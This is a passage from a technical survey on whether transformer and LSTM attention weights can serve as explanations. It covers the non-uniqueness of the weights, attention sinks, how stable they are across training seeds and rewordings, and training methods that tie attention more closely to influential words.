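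Let a be a row of attention weights over d_s tokens, and let T be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' value vectors after the head's output matrix. The head's output is aT. If each value vector has d_v dimensions, the rank of T is at most d_v, however long the text. The set of vectors x for which xT = 0, called the left null space of T, therefore has at least d_s − d_v dimensions. Adding any such x to the weights leaves the output unchanged:

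(a + x)T = aT + xT = aT

The new weights must also sum to 1 and be non-negative. The sum stays at 1 only if the entries of x add up to zero, which removes one more dimension. The weights stay non-negative if x is small enough, and x can always be scaled down enough because a softmax makes every original weight greater than zero. So when d_s − d_v > 1, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output. In BERT-base, d_v is 64, so for a text of 128 tokens each head's weights can move in at least 63 independent directions without changing the head's output. For texts of up to 64 tokens, the weights are normally unique.

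Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that this proof does not account for how the weights are computed. A head computes its scores from queries and keys, and the rank of the score matrix cannot exceed the dimension of the keys. The head may therefore be unable to produce many of the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar objection to Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues believed, but not always unique. They propose smaller keys or larger value vectors as a remedy.

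If the weights are not unique, some of the variation in a heatmap may have no effect on the head's output. Brunner and colleagues proposed removing this part by subtracting the weights' projection onto the null space, and called the result effective attention. In BERT, it was identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the two became less correlated as texts got longer.

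Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested whether effective attention leads to different conclusions from ordinary attention in BERT on five tasks. They computed effective attention using a singular value decomposition of the value matrix, where the directions with a singular value of zero span the null space. They then used a classifier to sort the heads' attention patterns by type. On RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one may follow from the other, vertical stripes, which mostly come from attention to separators, appeared in 27.9% of patterns with ordinary attention and 11.5% with effective attention. Blocks, where words attend within their own sentence, appeared in 4.5% and 32.6% respectively.

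Separators and punctuation also lost much of their weight in the final layer, while nouns, verbs and pronouns gained. The separator stayed prominent only on SST-2, whose short sentences probably leave little for the projection to remove. Attention to the classification token hardly changed, although Kobayashi and colleagues had found that it also contributed little. The methods can disagree because effective attention discards only weight that has no effect, and a short vector still has some effect.

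Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention for studying transformers because it is the part that contributes to the output. This is true of the weights as a whole, but reading effective attention as a new heatmap is risky. For "dull little film", with each value vector reduced to its output score, the projection turns weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) into (0.32, 0.24, 0.40). The output is still −4, but "film" now has the largest weight, even though it contributed only −0.5 to the actual weighted sum, compared with −3.2 from "dull".

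This happens because the projection finds the weights with the smallest norm that give the same output, regardless of which positions the head actually used. The example is extreme because its value vectors have one dimension, while those of a BERT head have 64. But with 512 tokens, a BERT head's null space still has at least 448 of the 512 dimensions, so the distortion could be large there too. Effective attention can also be negative or greater than 1, which makes it hard to interpret as a proportion.

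### Attention sinks

Large language models that generate text from left to right often give a lot of attention to the first token, which may only mark the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink as a token with a very large weight but very little content. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of heads. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it sometimes gets 20% to 50% of all the attention.

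The usual explanation is that the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is always available, and weight placed there has little effect on the head's output if the token's value vector is small. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the value vector of such a token, called a sink, has entries that vary much less than those of other tokens. BERT's separator token, which receives large weights and has short vectors, also seems to absorb unneeded weight.

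Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and many layers of averaging could make the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart. A head that attends mostly to a sink adds almost nothing to each token's vector.

This explains why a sink would be useful to a model, but not why the sink is the first token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) attributes the sink's position to averaging. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, while later tokens average several value vectors. If a token averages t independent vectors of variance σ² with equal weights, the result has variance σ²/t, but the first token keeps the full σ². The first token therefore strongly activates a few neurons in the network that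 follows the attention layer and develops extreme values in a few dimensions. When the researchers trained models without the requirement that weights sum to 1, the sinks shrank considerably and training converged faster. That result does not settle which account is right, because dropping the requirement also removes the need to put unused weight somewhere.

The details of how sinks form differ between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies three interacting parts of GPT-2 that produce its sink: a learned bias in the queries, the first layer's processing of position information, and the structure of the matrix that computes the keys. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models lack some of these parts and still have sinks, so no single mechanism can explain them all. In the experiments in *Attention Needs to Focus*,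 position mattered more than meaning. A fixed mask token became the sink when the researchers put it second in every training text, but not when they put it more than about 16 tokens from the start.

A model may depend on a sink even though the sink has no content. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an attempt to save memory by keeping only a model's most recent tokens. The model's predictions became drastically worse once the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of them solved the problem. For example, if a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and two words 0.06 and 0.04, the softmax raises the words' weights to 0.6 and 0.4 when the first token is removed. A head that was nearly idle then contributes ten times as much. An erasure test would show that the first token matters enormously, even though that token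 carries no information about the text.

In a heatmap, the sink makes every other word look negligible. If it is removed and the other weights are rescaled, an idle head appears to attend strongly to one word. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the weights by the lengths of the value vectors, which shows that the head contributes little in total.

Some researchers think that sinks do carry information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a rival view in which the model stores information in a sink and retrieves it later. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which sinks encode global information that influences the output of models that process images and text. This view can't fully explain the sink at the first token of a left-to-right model, because that token never attends to later tokens and so cannot store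 anything about them. It is more plausible for sinks elsewhere, such as the uninformative image patches that also attract attention in image-and-text models.

Some newer designs are meant to remove the need for a sink. One adds a gate after the attention computation that scales the head's output by an amount that depends on the input. A head with nothing to contribute can then output nothing. This should leave fewer heatmaps dominated by the first token, but it creates another way for a word to have high attention and little influence. If the gate is nearly closed, even a weight of 0.9 on a meaningful word has almost no effect, and the attention weights don't show that the gate is nearly closed.

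## How much do attention weights vary between training runs and between similar inputs?

Retraining a classifier with a new random seed can change which words it attends to while leaving its accuracy almost the same. How much attention changes depends heavily on the dataset and, in one case, on the label. Lightly rewording the input can also change attention weights, though several studies of rewording measured other word-importance scores instead.

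### Ten seeds, one design

The fullest study of seeds in text classifiers is *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, by Pranava Madhyastha and Rishabh Jain (not the Jain of Jain and Wallace). They reused Jain and Wallace's code to train BiLSTM classifiers with attention, along with convolutional networks (CNNs), on six binary classification tasks and SNLI. For each task they trained ten models that differed only in their random seed. They repeated the CNN experiment with 100 seeds on SST, AG News and IMDB and saw similar patterns.

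They compared the attention weights from two runs in two ways. Relative entropy is the KL term from the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), and it has no upper limit. Jaccard distance ignores the sizes of the weights and compares only the top 20% of words in each run:

Jaccard distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the two sets of top words. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important units differed between runs. In one of their examples, two CNNs classify the same sentence correctly and confidently while attending to completely different words.

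If the 40% to 60% are Jaccard distances, two runs share 75% of their top words at a distance of 40% and 57% at a distance of 60%. Two random picks of 20% of the words would share only 20% of them, a distance of about 89%. Attention is therefore much more consistent than chance, but a reader can't count on any particular highlighted word still being highlighted after retraining. The BiLSTMs were somewhat less stable than the CNNs, and attention was especially unstable on the diabetes task.

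Other explanations changed with the seed too. Relative entropy between gradient scores from different runs closely followed the pattern for attention, and the top words chosen by LIME also differed. Some of LIME's variation may come from its random sampling. Gradients involve no sampling, so their variation is better evidence that the runs respond differently to the same words. The instability is therefore at least partly in the models themselves.

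Accuracy also varied between runs. For the diabetes CNNs, it had a standard deviation of 2.26 percentage points, so part of their disagreement about words could be between stronger and weaker models. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned four pretrained transformers, including BERT, on four datasets. They trained each one twice, changing only the starting parameters of the small layers above the pretrained encoder. To reduce the effect of differences in accuracy, they compared explanations only for texts on which both models gave the same answer.

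Their results show how much word scores can vary under these conditions, though they did not test attention weights. They took the top-scoring 25% of words from each model and measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number that appeared in either set. This overlap averaged 56% to 68% for three gradient-based methods and 65% for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by removing words. Random picks would give about 14%.

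Zafar and colleagues then compared a trained model with a copy whose upper layers were reset to random values. The overlap was still 50% to 69% for the gradient-based methods, almost as high as between two trained models, but fell to 29% for SHAP. Much of the agreement between gradient explanations therefore came from the shared encoder and had little to do with how the trained layers reached their decision, which shows that explanations can be stable for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

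### Averaging the parameters

Madhyastha and Jain suggest that seeds matter because each run starts from a different point and sees the training texts in a different order, so the runs settle on different solutions. Their remedy, Aggressive Stochastic Weight Averaging (ASWA), averages the model's parameters over the course of training. (The "weights" in its name are all the model's learned parameters, not its attention weights.) After each training update, it adjusts a running average W̄ towards the current parameters W:

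W̄ ← W̄ + (W − W̄)/(n + 1)

where n is the number of updates so far. At the end of each pass through the training data, the model's parameters are reset to W̄ and training continues from there. Standard stochastic weight averaging normally begins only when training is at least three-quarters complete, whereas ASWA begins with the first update. A variant called NASWA, for norm-filtered ASWA, updates the average only when the parameters have shifted more than they typically have since the last time it did so.

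The table gives mean accuracy over ten seeds in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Dataset | CNN, ordinary | CNN, ASWA | BiLSTM, ordinary | BiLSTM, ASWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.8 (0.79) | 90.2 (0.25) | 89.1 (1.34) | 90.2 (0.32) |
| Diabetes | 87.4 (2.26) | 85.9 (0.25) | 87.7 (1.44) | 87.7 (0.60) |
| SST | 82.0 (1.01) | 82.5 (0.39) | 81.9 (1.11) | 82.0 (0.60) |
| Anemia | 90.6 (0.98) | 91.9 (0.20) | 91.6 (0.49) | 91.8 (0.34) |
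| AG News | 95.5 (0.23) | 96.0 (0.11) | 95.5 (0.32) | 96.1 (0.17) |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 84.6 (2.65) | 84.4 (0.54) | 84.7 (1.79) | 83.8 (0.45) |

Madhyastha and Jain report that averaging reduced the standard deviation by 72%. Their table shows that reduction for the CNNs, but an average reduction of about 55% for the BiLSTMs. Accuracy usually stayed about the same or rose slightly, but it fell by 1.5 points for the CNN on the diabetes task.

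Attention became more consistent too. In one set of CNN results, both methods cut the average relative entropy between runs by about 60%. The Jaccard distances also fell, which shows that the runs' highest-ranked words overlapped more. Relative entropy alone can't show this, because it would also fall if averaging spread attention more evenly over the text, since two nearly uniform sets of weights are always similar. Gradient and LIME explanations also became more consistent, so ASWA seems to make the models themselves more alike, which is different from adding a constraint on their attention.

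### Where attention holds steady

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight BiLSTM classifiers with different seeds to measure how much attention normally varies, so that they could judge whether Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights were unusually far from the originals. For each text, they plotted the largest JSD from the base model's attention.

On SST, attention was "surprisingly robust" to the seed, even though the plot used the largest difference for each sentence. On the diabetes task, attention in the negative cases was "relatively arbitrary" across seeds. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that finding very different adversarial weights for those cases is therefore less impressive, since retraining with a new seed also changes the weights greatly.

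In this experiment, attention was unstable across seeds in one class of one dataset but stable on SST, though later papers sometimes cite it as showing that attention is unstable across seeds in general. The two seed studies agree on this contrast. Madhyastha and Jain chose SST and diabetes for their gradient experiment because attention instability was at the low end of the range on SST and at the high end on diabetes.

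The results probably differ by label because a summary that never mentions diabetes contains no particular words for the model to attend to.

### Why training leaves some weights free

The way attention learns helps explain this pattern. In the BiLSTM classifier, let s_t = θ·h_t be the output score of position t, so that the raw output is z = Σ α_t s_t. The weights α come from the attention scores e through a softmax, whose derivative is

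∂α_k/∂e_t = α_k(δ_kt − α_t)

where δ_kt is 1 if k = t and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by s_k and summing over k gives the effect of one attention score on the output:

∂z/∂e_t = α_t s_t − α_t Σ_k α_k s_k = α_t(s_t − z)

With the usual cross-entropy loss L and a correct label y of 0 or 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to z is ŷ − y, the error in the predicted probability. The training signal for position t is therefore

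∂L/∂e_t = (ŷ − y) α_t (s_t − z)

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the general form for a transformer head, whose output is a vector. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same kind of expression and compares it to reinforcement learning, where an action becomes more likely only if it does better than the current average. Likewise, training raises a position's attention score only if that position moves the output towards the right label more than the weighted average does.

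Suppose that "dull little film" has equal attention weights and output scores of −3, 0 and 0, and that the correct label is "negative" (y = 0). Then z is −1 and ŷ is 0.27. The gradient is −0.18 for "dull" and 0.09 for each of the other words. Training subtracts the gradient, so attention moves towards "dull". If all three words instead had an output score of −1, the prediction and the loss would be the same, but every gradient would be zero, so training on this text would not shift attention towards any word.

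Training barely constrains how attention is distributed among positions that contribute similarly to the output. Positions are more likely to do so when their hidden states are similar, as Mohankumar and colleagues found them to be in ordinary LSTMs. But the hidden states must still differ somewhat for the weights to vary between seeds, because identical states would get uniform weights in every run.

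The other two factors in the gradient can also preserve chance effects of the starting parameters. The error ŷ − y shrinks as the model becomes confident in the right answer, so the gradient shrinks too, even if the attention is oddly placed. A position with a very small α_t also gets a very small gradient, so a useful word that starts with little attention may be slow to gain more.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe a feedback loop between attention and the vectors it multiplies. A vector with more attention receives a larger update, which makes it more helpful and so increases its attention further. In a review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful", a slight early advantage for either word could grow. Training runs with different seeds may then weight the two words differently, even though both matter. Weights on negative diabetes summaries vary for a different reason, which is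 that these summaries lack any distinctive word.

The derivation covers one text at a time, but a real model scores every text with the same parameters. Its attention weights on a text that contributes no gradient therefore still change as it learns from other texts, and they depend largely on those texts and on the starting parameters. This fits the diabetes results well, but neither seed study measured the gradients, so it is only a likely explanation.

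### Attention heads in transformers

Comparing two runs of a transformer is harder because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so head 2 in one model may have the same function as head 7 in another. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, therefore matched heads by their attention patterns. They trained small GPT-style language models from scratch, 50 times for each design with two, four or eight layers and five times for each version of the 12-layer GPT-2-small. For each head, they measured the cosine similarity between its attention weights and those of every head in the same layer of another run, averaged over a set of prompts. They kept the highest similarity and averaged it over the other runs.

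In a model with eight layers, the average similarity between training runs was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the drop in similarity was larger in deeper models. The heads in these layers were also the least like their neighbours, so a head without a close match in another run has few substitutes.

Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens, but part of the fall may come from the measure itself. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, so every head has the same weight there. If every token attends only to itself in one head and only to the first token in another, the two heads have a cosine similarity of 0.2 on a 5-token prompt and 0.02 on a 50-token prompt, purely because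 they must agree on the first token. For the same reason, a score of 0.70 on short prompts does not mean that 70% of the attention is the same.

Weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every update, made attention heads more stable. Bali and colleagues tried it after noticing that layers with larger query matrices tended to be less stable. Switching from the optimiser Adam to AdamW, a version with weight decay, clearly improved stability in the standard 8- and 12-layer models but helped little in shallower ones. The models predicted text about as well as before. Like ASWA, weight decay made attention more consistent by changing how the whole model trains, without a penalty on the attention weights themselves.

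The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, varied less between runs than the heads did. This suggests that different attention patterns can supply similar information to the rest of the network. However, Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with centred kernel alignment, which checks whether two models have the same pattern of similarities among their internal vectors and ignores rotations of those vectors. Its scores are not directly comparable with cosines between attention weights, so the comparison is loose.

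Unstable heads may still be important. When Bali and colleagues disabled heads one at a time, the unstable ones became relatively more important in later layers, although the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

The Pythia language models come with nine training runs per size, each with a different random seed. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in every run, but in different layers. In the smallest model, the strongest ones were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

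Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same pattern for heads that help with ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", for example, "marinated" shows that "lamb" means the meat. The head that gave the most attention to such cues was in layer 3 in about half of the runs of the 14-million-parameter model, and in layer 4 in the other half. In all runs, the attention of these heads rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Across these seeds, the model therefore consistently learns to attend to the clarifying word, but the layer that does this most strongly varies.

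### How far can a small edit move attention?

A change to the input reaches the attention weights only through the attention scores, and mathematics limits what the softmax can do with it. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, derives the exact limit for small changes. For an ordinary softmax, if no score changes by more than a small amount ε, the summed absolute change in the weights is at most about βε, where

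β = 4 max_S α(S)(1 − α(S))

and α(S) is the total weight on a set of positions S. The factor β is largest, at 1, when some set of positions holds exactly half the weight. For weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the most even split is 0.8 against 0.2, so β is 0.64. Raising the first score by 0.1 and lowering the other two by 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.83, 0.085 and 0.085. The summed change is 0.06, just under the limit of 0.064.

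Because β never exceeds 1, the softmax cannot turn a tiny change in the scores into a large change in attention. If the weights move from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), their absolute changes sum to 1.4, so at least one score must have changed by 1.4 or more. A large shift in attention must therefore come from the parts of the model that compute the scores.

For noise added to the embeddings, the limit extends one step further back. In additive attention with a fixed query, the score is e_t = vᵀ tanh(W₁h_t + constant), and tanh never changes faster than its input. It follows that

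|Δe_t| ≤ ‖v‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖Δh_t‖

Small noise can therefore change attention weights a lot only if the learned parameters v and W₁ are large or if the encoder magnifies the noise before it reaches the hidden states. In a transformer, Emadi's bound grows with the size of the query and key matrices. Bali and colleagues found less agreement between seeds in layers with large query matrices, so weight decay might make attention more stable both between seeds and under noise, but they tested its effect only between seeds.

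Attention can become more concentrated without becoming more stable. Emadi followed three language models with 774 million parameters through early training, as the average largest weight for a token rose from 0.010 to 0.174. At every layer and checkpoint in the sample, β stayed close to 1 for at least half of the sampled tokens. It can fall close to zero only when a single weight dominates. With a weight of 0.99 on one position, β is about 0.04. A head that puts nearly all its attention on an attention sink is therefore very stable by this measure, although its heatmap does not show which words are important.

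We can infer little about synonyms from these limits, because the embeddings of "horrible" and "terrible" can be far apart even if a person regards the words as interchangeable. Swapping one for the other can then change every hidden state the encoder produces.

### Rewording the text

Rivière and Trott measured how attention changed when they inserted a nearly meaningless phrase between the clue and the ambiguous word, turning "friendly lamb" into "friendly sort of lamb". In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, one head in layer 3 still attended to "friendly". Another head in the same layer, which had given an average weight of 0.76 to the clue in the original sentences, now attended mostly to "of".

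The second head had usually attended to the preceding word and still did so after the edit, so its weights moved to the word that now held that position. The original heatmap was therefore easy to misread, because the head seemed to be picking out the clue when it was largely following position. A change in a heatmap after a harmless edit is not enough to show that the model is processing the sentence differently.

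In the 410-million-parameter model, several heads kept attending to the clue after the insertion. Some also attended to it when it was a different part of speech, as in "He swung the bat", while in the smaller model almost entirely different heads responded to verbs and nouns. This is limited evidence that attention becomes more robust as models grow, since it comes from only two model sizes. Disabling the relevant heads also harmed the larger model much less, so its steadier attention mattered less to the result.

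Synonym swaps are a harsher test, because a search can look for the swaps that change the explanation most. Yin and colleagues designed such a search for explanation methods. It starts with the word that the explanation ranks highest, tries synonyms for it, and keeps the one that most changes the ranking of all the words, then moves on to the next word. The search stops when it has replaced a set number of words or when the model's prediction score has changed by more than a set amount. The reworded text gets almost the same score from the model, but its explanation is as different as the search could make it.

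Yin and colleagues applied the test to gradients and other attribution methods, not to attention. The table shows the rank correlation between the explanations for BERT before and after the swaps. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a neutral value and measures the drop in the prediction.

| Word score | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
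| Gradient multiplied by the embedding | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Random scores | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.39 |

Random scores are negative because the search keeps the swaps that reorder the words most. The first two rows use the same gradients from the same models and differ only in how they convert each gradient vector into one number, yet one is far more stable than the other. Instability under rewording can therefore come from the scoring method even when the model treats the two texts alike. Results for gradients cannot replace measurements of attention weights.

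A gentler approach is to swap words by hand in sentences built from templates. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) compare gradient explanations for pairs such as "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because", where the next word might be "she". They reason that the swapped words keep the same genders, so the model should reach its prediction in the same way for both sentences, and a faithful explanation should therefore barely change.

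That expectation is sensible for a person who knows both words equally well, but a language model may have learned a stronger link between "she" and "woman" than between "she" and "nun". It could then rely more on other words in the "nun" case, and a faithful explanation would change. Yin and colleagues require the prediction score to stay nearly constant, but this does not rule out such a change, because a model can reach the same score for different reasons. The same problem affects Hu and colleagues' comparison of attention for "horrible" and "terrible" in *SEAT*.

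### Two runs are two models

Madhyastha and Jain assume that a model that performs well should base a decision on about the same factors whatever the seed. The variation in gradients is a reason to doubt this. If two runs rely on different words, their heatmaps can differ and each still be faithful to its own model.

An erasure test could help to show whether a difference between two models' heatmaps is more than noise. A researcher would delete the first model's top words from a text, measure how far each model's prediction falls, and then repeat the test with the second model's top words. If each model's prediction falls further when its own top words are deleted, the difference between the heatmaps reflects a real difference between the models. If deleting either set of words lowers both models' predictions equally, the difference in attention reveals little about how either model works.

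For negative diabetes summaries, attention weights vary with the random seed, and Jain and Wallace could also change them drastically without changing the prediction. The runs therefore probably disagree because the weights hardly affect the prediction, not because the models reach the same answer for different reasons.

Seed variation is a bigger problem when people use heatmaps to learn about the task. A doctor might look at a diabetes classifier's attention to learn which details in a patient's notes are signs of the disease. If retraining with another seed would have highlighted other details, the heatmap describes one training run rather than diabetes. Bali and colleagues similarly warn that components found inside a model trained on data about a disease should not count as an account of the disease until they recur across many starting points. Trott argues more generally that a finding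 about one trained model needs justification before anyone extends it to others, and that some of its features may carry over while others do not.

Researchers who want to learn about a task can train several models and keep only the words that most of them highlight. This filters out accidents of a single run, but a particular deployed model may not rely on the remaining words. Words may also recur across models without being relevant to the task. Zafar and colleagues found that a trained model's gradient explanations agreed almost as well with those of a model whose upper layers were random as with those of another trained model, so a sound check would also include models that have not learned the task.

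## Can training tie attention weights more closely to the words that matter?

Three methods from 2020 and 2021 change how a classifier is built or trained so that a large attention weight more often marks an influential word. All three work to some extent, largely by making the model rely more on individual words and less on context. However, some of the reported gains may come from changes in the models rather than more accurate heatmaps.

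### Making hidden states differ

Mohankumar and colleagues blamed misleading attention on hidden states that are too similar, as measured by conicity. They tried two remedies on classifiers with a one-directional LSTM. Their orthogonal LSTM computes a hidden state ĥ_t in the usual way, then subtracts the part of it that points along the sum of the earlier ones:

h_t = ĥ_t − (ĥ_tᵀ h̄_t / h̄_tᵀ h̄_t) h̄_t, where h̄_t = h₁ + … + h_{t−1}

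If the earlier hidden states sum to (2, 0) and the new one is (3, 1), the subtraction removes (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1).

Each hidden state is then at right angles to the sum of those before it, so by Pythagoras, the squared length of their total is the sum of their squared lengths. If all m hidden states have the same length, conicity is 1/√m, about as low as for unrelated vectors. The orthogonal LSTM's measured conicity on SST averaged 0.28, compared with 0.68 for the ordinary LSTM. Two hidden states can still be similar, because the constraint applies only to the sum. After (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the next hidden state can be (0.7, −0.7), which is only 45 degrees from the first.

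Their diversity LSTM leaves the architecture alone and adds conicity to the training loss:

L = −log p(y) + λ · conicity(h₁, …, h_m)

Here p(y) is the probability of the correct label, and λ was 0.5 on most datasets, 0.2 on CNN and 0.1 on SNLI. This method is more flexible because the model can keep similar hidden states where they improve accuracy enough. Conicity fell by between 71% and 93%.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The no-context model processes each word separately before applying attention.

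| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No-context model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| IMDB | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
| Yelp | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
| SNLI | 78.23 | 76.96 | 76.46 | 75.35 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 40.10 | 40.20 | 56.10 | 33.20 |
| CNN (question answering) | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 |

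The loss in accuracy is small on most tasks but substantial on CNN. On SST, neither variant beat the no-context model, so a developer could use that simpler encoder instead. Jain and Wallace had already found that attention agrees better with gradients when the encoder ignores context. There is more reason to use the diversity LSTM on Yelp, where it lost 0.2 points and the no-context model lost 2.75.

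Both variants were more sensitive to shuffled attention weights than the ordinary LSTM. Their predicted labels also usually changed sooner when Mohankumar and colleagues removed hidden states in order of attention. Low conicity does not guarantee either result. The vectors (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a conicity of only 0.10, but an output layer with θ = (4, 0) gives both a score of 4, so changing the attention weights would not change the prediction.

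These tests still concern hidden states, which may not represent the words at their positions. If an encoder stored each word one position late, its hidden states would be as varied as the words, and shuffling the attention weights would greatly change its predictions. But every heatmap would highlight the wrong word.

Another of their tests is more informative because it runs the model on selected words. For each model, they trained a generator to pick a short set of words from which the model could still predict the label, then measured the share of attention those words received. On SST, that share rose from 35% to 62%, even though the selected words fell from 24% to 17.5% of the text. On Amazon, it rose only from 35% to 40% while the selected words grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so they received less attention relative to their share of the text than before.

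The average Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients also rose from 0.54 to 0.76 across the 14 datasets, though on SNLI it fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Part of the rise is predictable if the new encoders mix information between words less, because a word's gradient then depends more on its own attention weight.

With the diversity LSTM, punctuation's share of attention fell from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp and from 34.0% to 13.8% on Amazon, and adjectives gained attention in sentiment tasks. Fifteen computer science graduates compared heatmaps for 200 texts from each of four datasets. They preferred the diversity LSTM's heatmaps for 72.3% of Yelp reviews, 62.2% of SNLI pairs, 88.4% of Quora question pairs and 99.0% of the simplest bAbI questions. These preferences show that the heatmaps became more plausible, although on SNLI the new heatmaps agreed less with gradients than the old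 ones did.

### Keeping each word in its own hidden state

Tutek and Šnajder addressed the problem of hidden states that lose their own words, which ordinary training does nothing to prevent. They modified Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM in four ways, where e_t is the embedding of the word at position t:

- Concatenation joins the embedding to the BiLSTM's output, so h_t = [rnn(e_t); e_t].
- A residual connection adds the two, so h_t = e_t + rnn(e_t).
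- Tying adds the penalty (δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖² to the loss, where T is the number of words and δ sets the strength.
- The masked-word objective hides 15% of the words at random and trains the same encoder to predict them from their context, alongside the classification task.

The table gives F1 in percent for models with additive attention, averaged over five runs. The figures in brackets are the changes in F1 after shuffling the attention weights.

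| Dataset | Ordinary | Concatenation | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.7 (−4.7) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.9 (−2.6) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.3 (−28.2) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (−13.4) | 88.3 (−14.0) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 92.8 (−22.2) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

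Tying and masked words made predictions depend much more on the attention weights and usually lowered F1 by about a point. On IMDB, uniform weights lowered F1 by 10.0 points in the ordinary model and 56.2 in the tied one.

Concatenation preserves every embedding in full, yet it made predictions markedly more sensitive to shuffling only on 20 Newsgroups. Tutek and Šnajder report that residual connections gave comparable results. With concatenation, the output score at a position is the sum of one part from the BiLSTM and another from the embedding. The model can keep relying on the BiLSTM part, which may still be almost the same at every position. Tying attention to the words that matter therefore also requires keeping the encoder from spreading the evidence for a label to other positions.

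Tying does both, because a hidden state close to its own embedding can hold little information about other words. With a very large δ, h_t would equal e_t and the model would apply attention directly to the embeddings. F1 falls only slightly, partly because these classification tasks need little context.

Tying also lowered the average probability that a model gives its label when all the attention is on one position, from 0.71 to 0.59 on SST and from 0.89 to 0.62 on AG News. For most words, this probability should be near 0.5, since a neutral word on its own should leave the model undecided. Tutek and Šnajder recommend that people who want interpretable attention choose the model with the lowest average among those that are equally accurate.

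*Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling* (Tutek, 2022), a doctoral thesis, tests three kinds of recurrent encoder with one to three layers. Tying consistently helped hidden states retain their words, while the masked-word objective gave inconsistent results that varied widely between runs. The thesis also measures attention to words in a sentiment dictionary. From its figures, these words received 25% of the attention in ordinary models and 38% in tied ones on SST, and 26% and 46% on IMDB. This is mainly evidence of plausibility, because the dictionary lists words that people associate with sentiment, which may not be the words the model uses.

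### Does a fragile prediction make attention more interpretable?

Tutek and Šnajder call a prediction fragile if changing the attention weights easily changes it. They agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that robustness to such changes is not necessarily bad, but they count fragility in favour of interpretability because fewer alternative heatmaps are then compatible with the same prediction.

This is a good answer to the objection that the weights do not matter, but that objection was a serious one for some of the study's own early models. Under the default starting values, dot-product attention always converged to uniform weights, and altering the weights never changed the F1 score. The models had therefore learned nothing through attention that a heatmap could show. Drawing the query's starting values from a wider distribution fixed the problem.

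But fragility does not show that the heatmap highlights the right words. The imaginary encoder that stores words one position late would also make fragile predictions. The SNLI models of Vashishth and colleagues, in which the hypothesis could affect the answer only through the attention weights, made fragile predictions too. More fragility is also not always better. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", moving weight from one to the other should not change the prediction.

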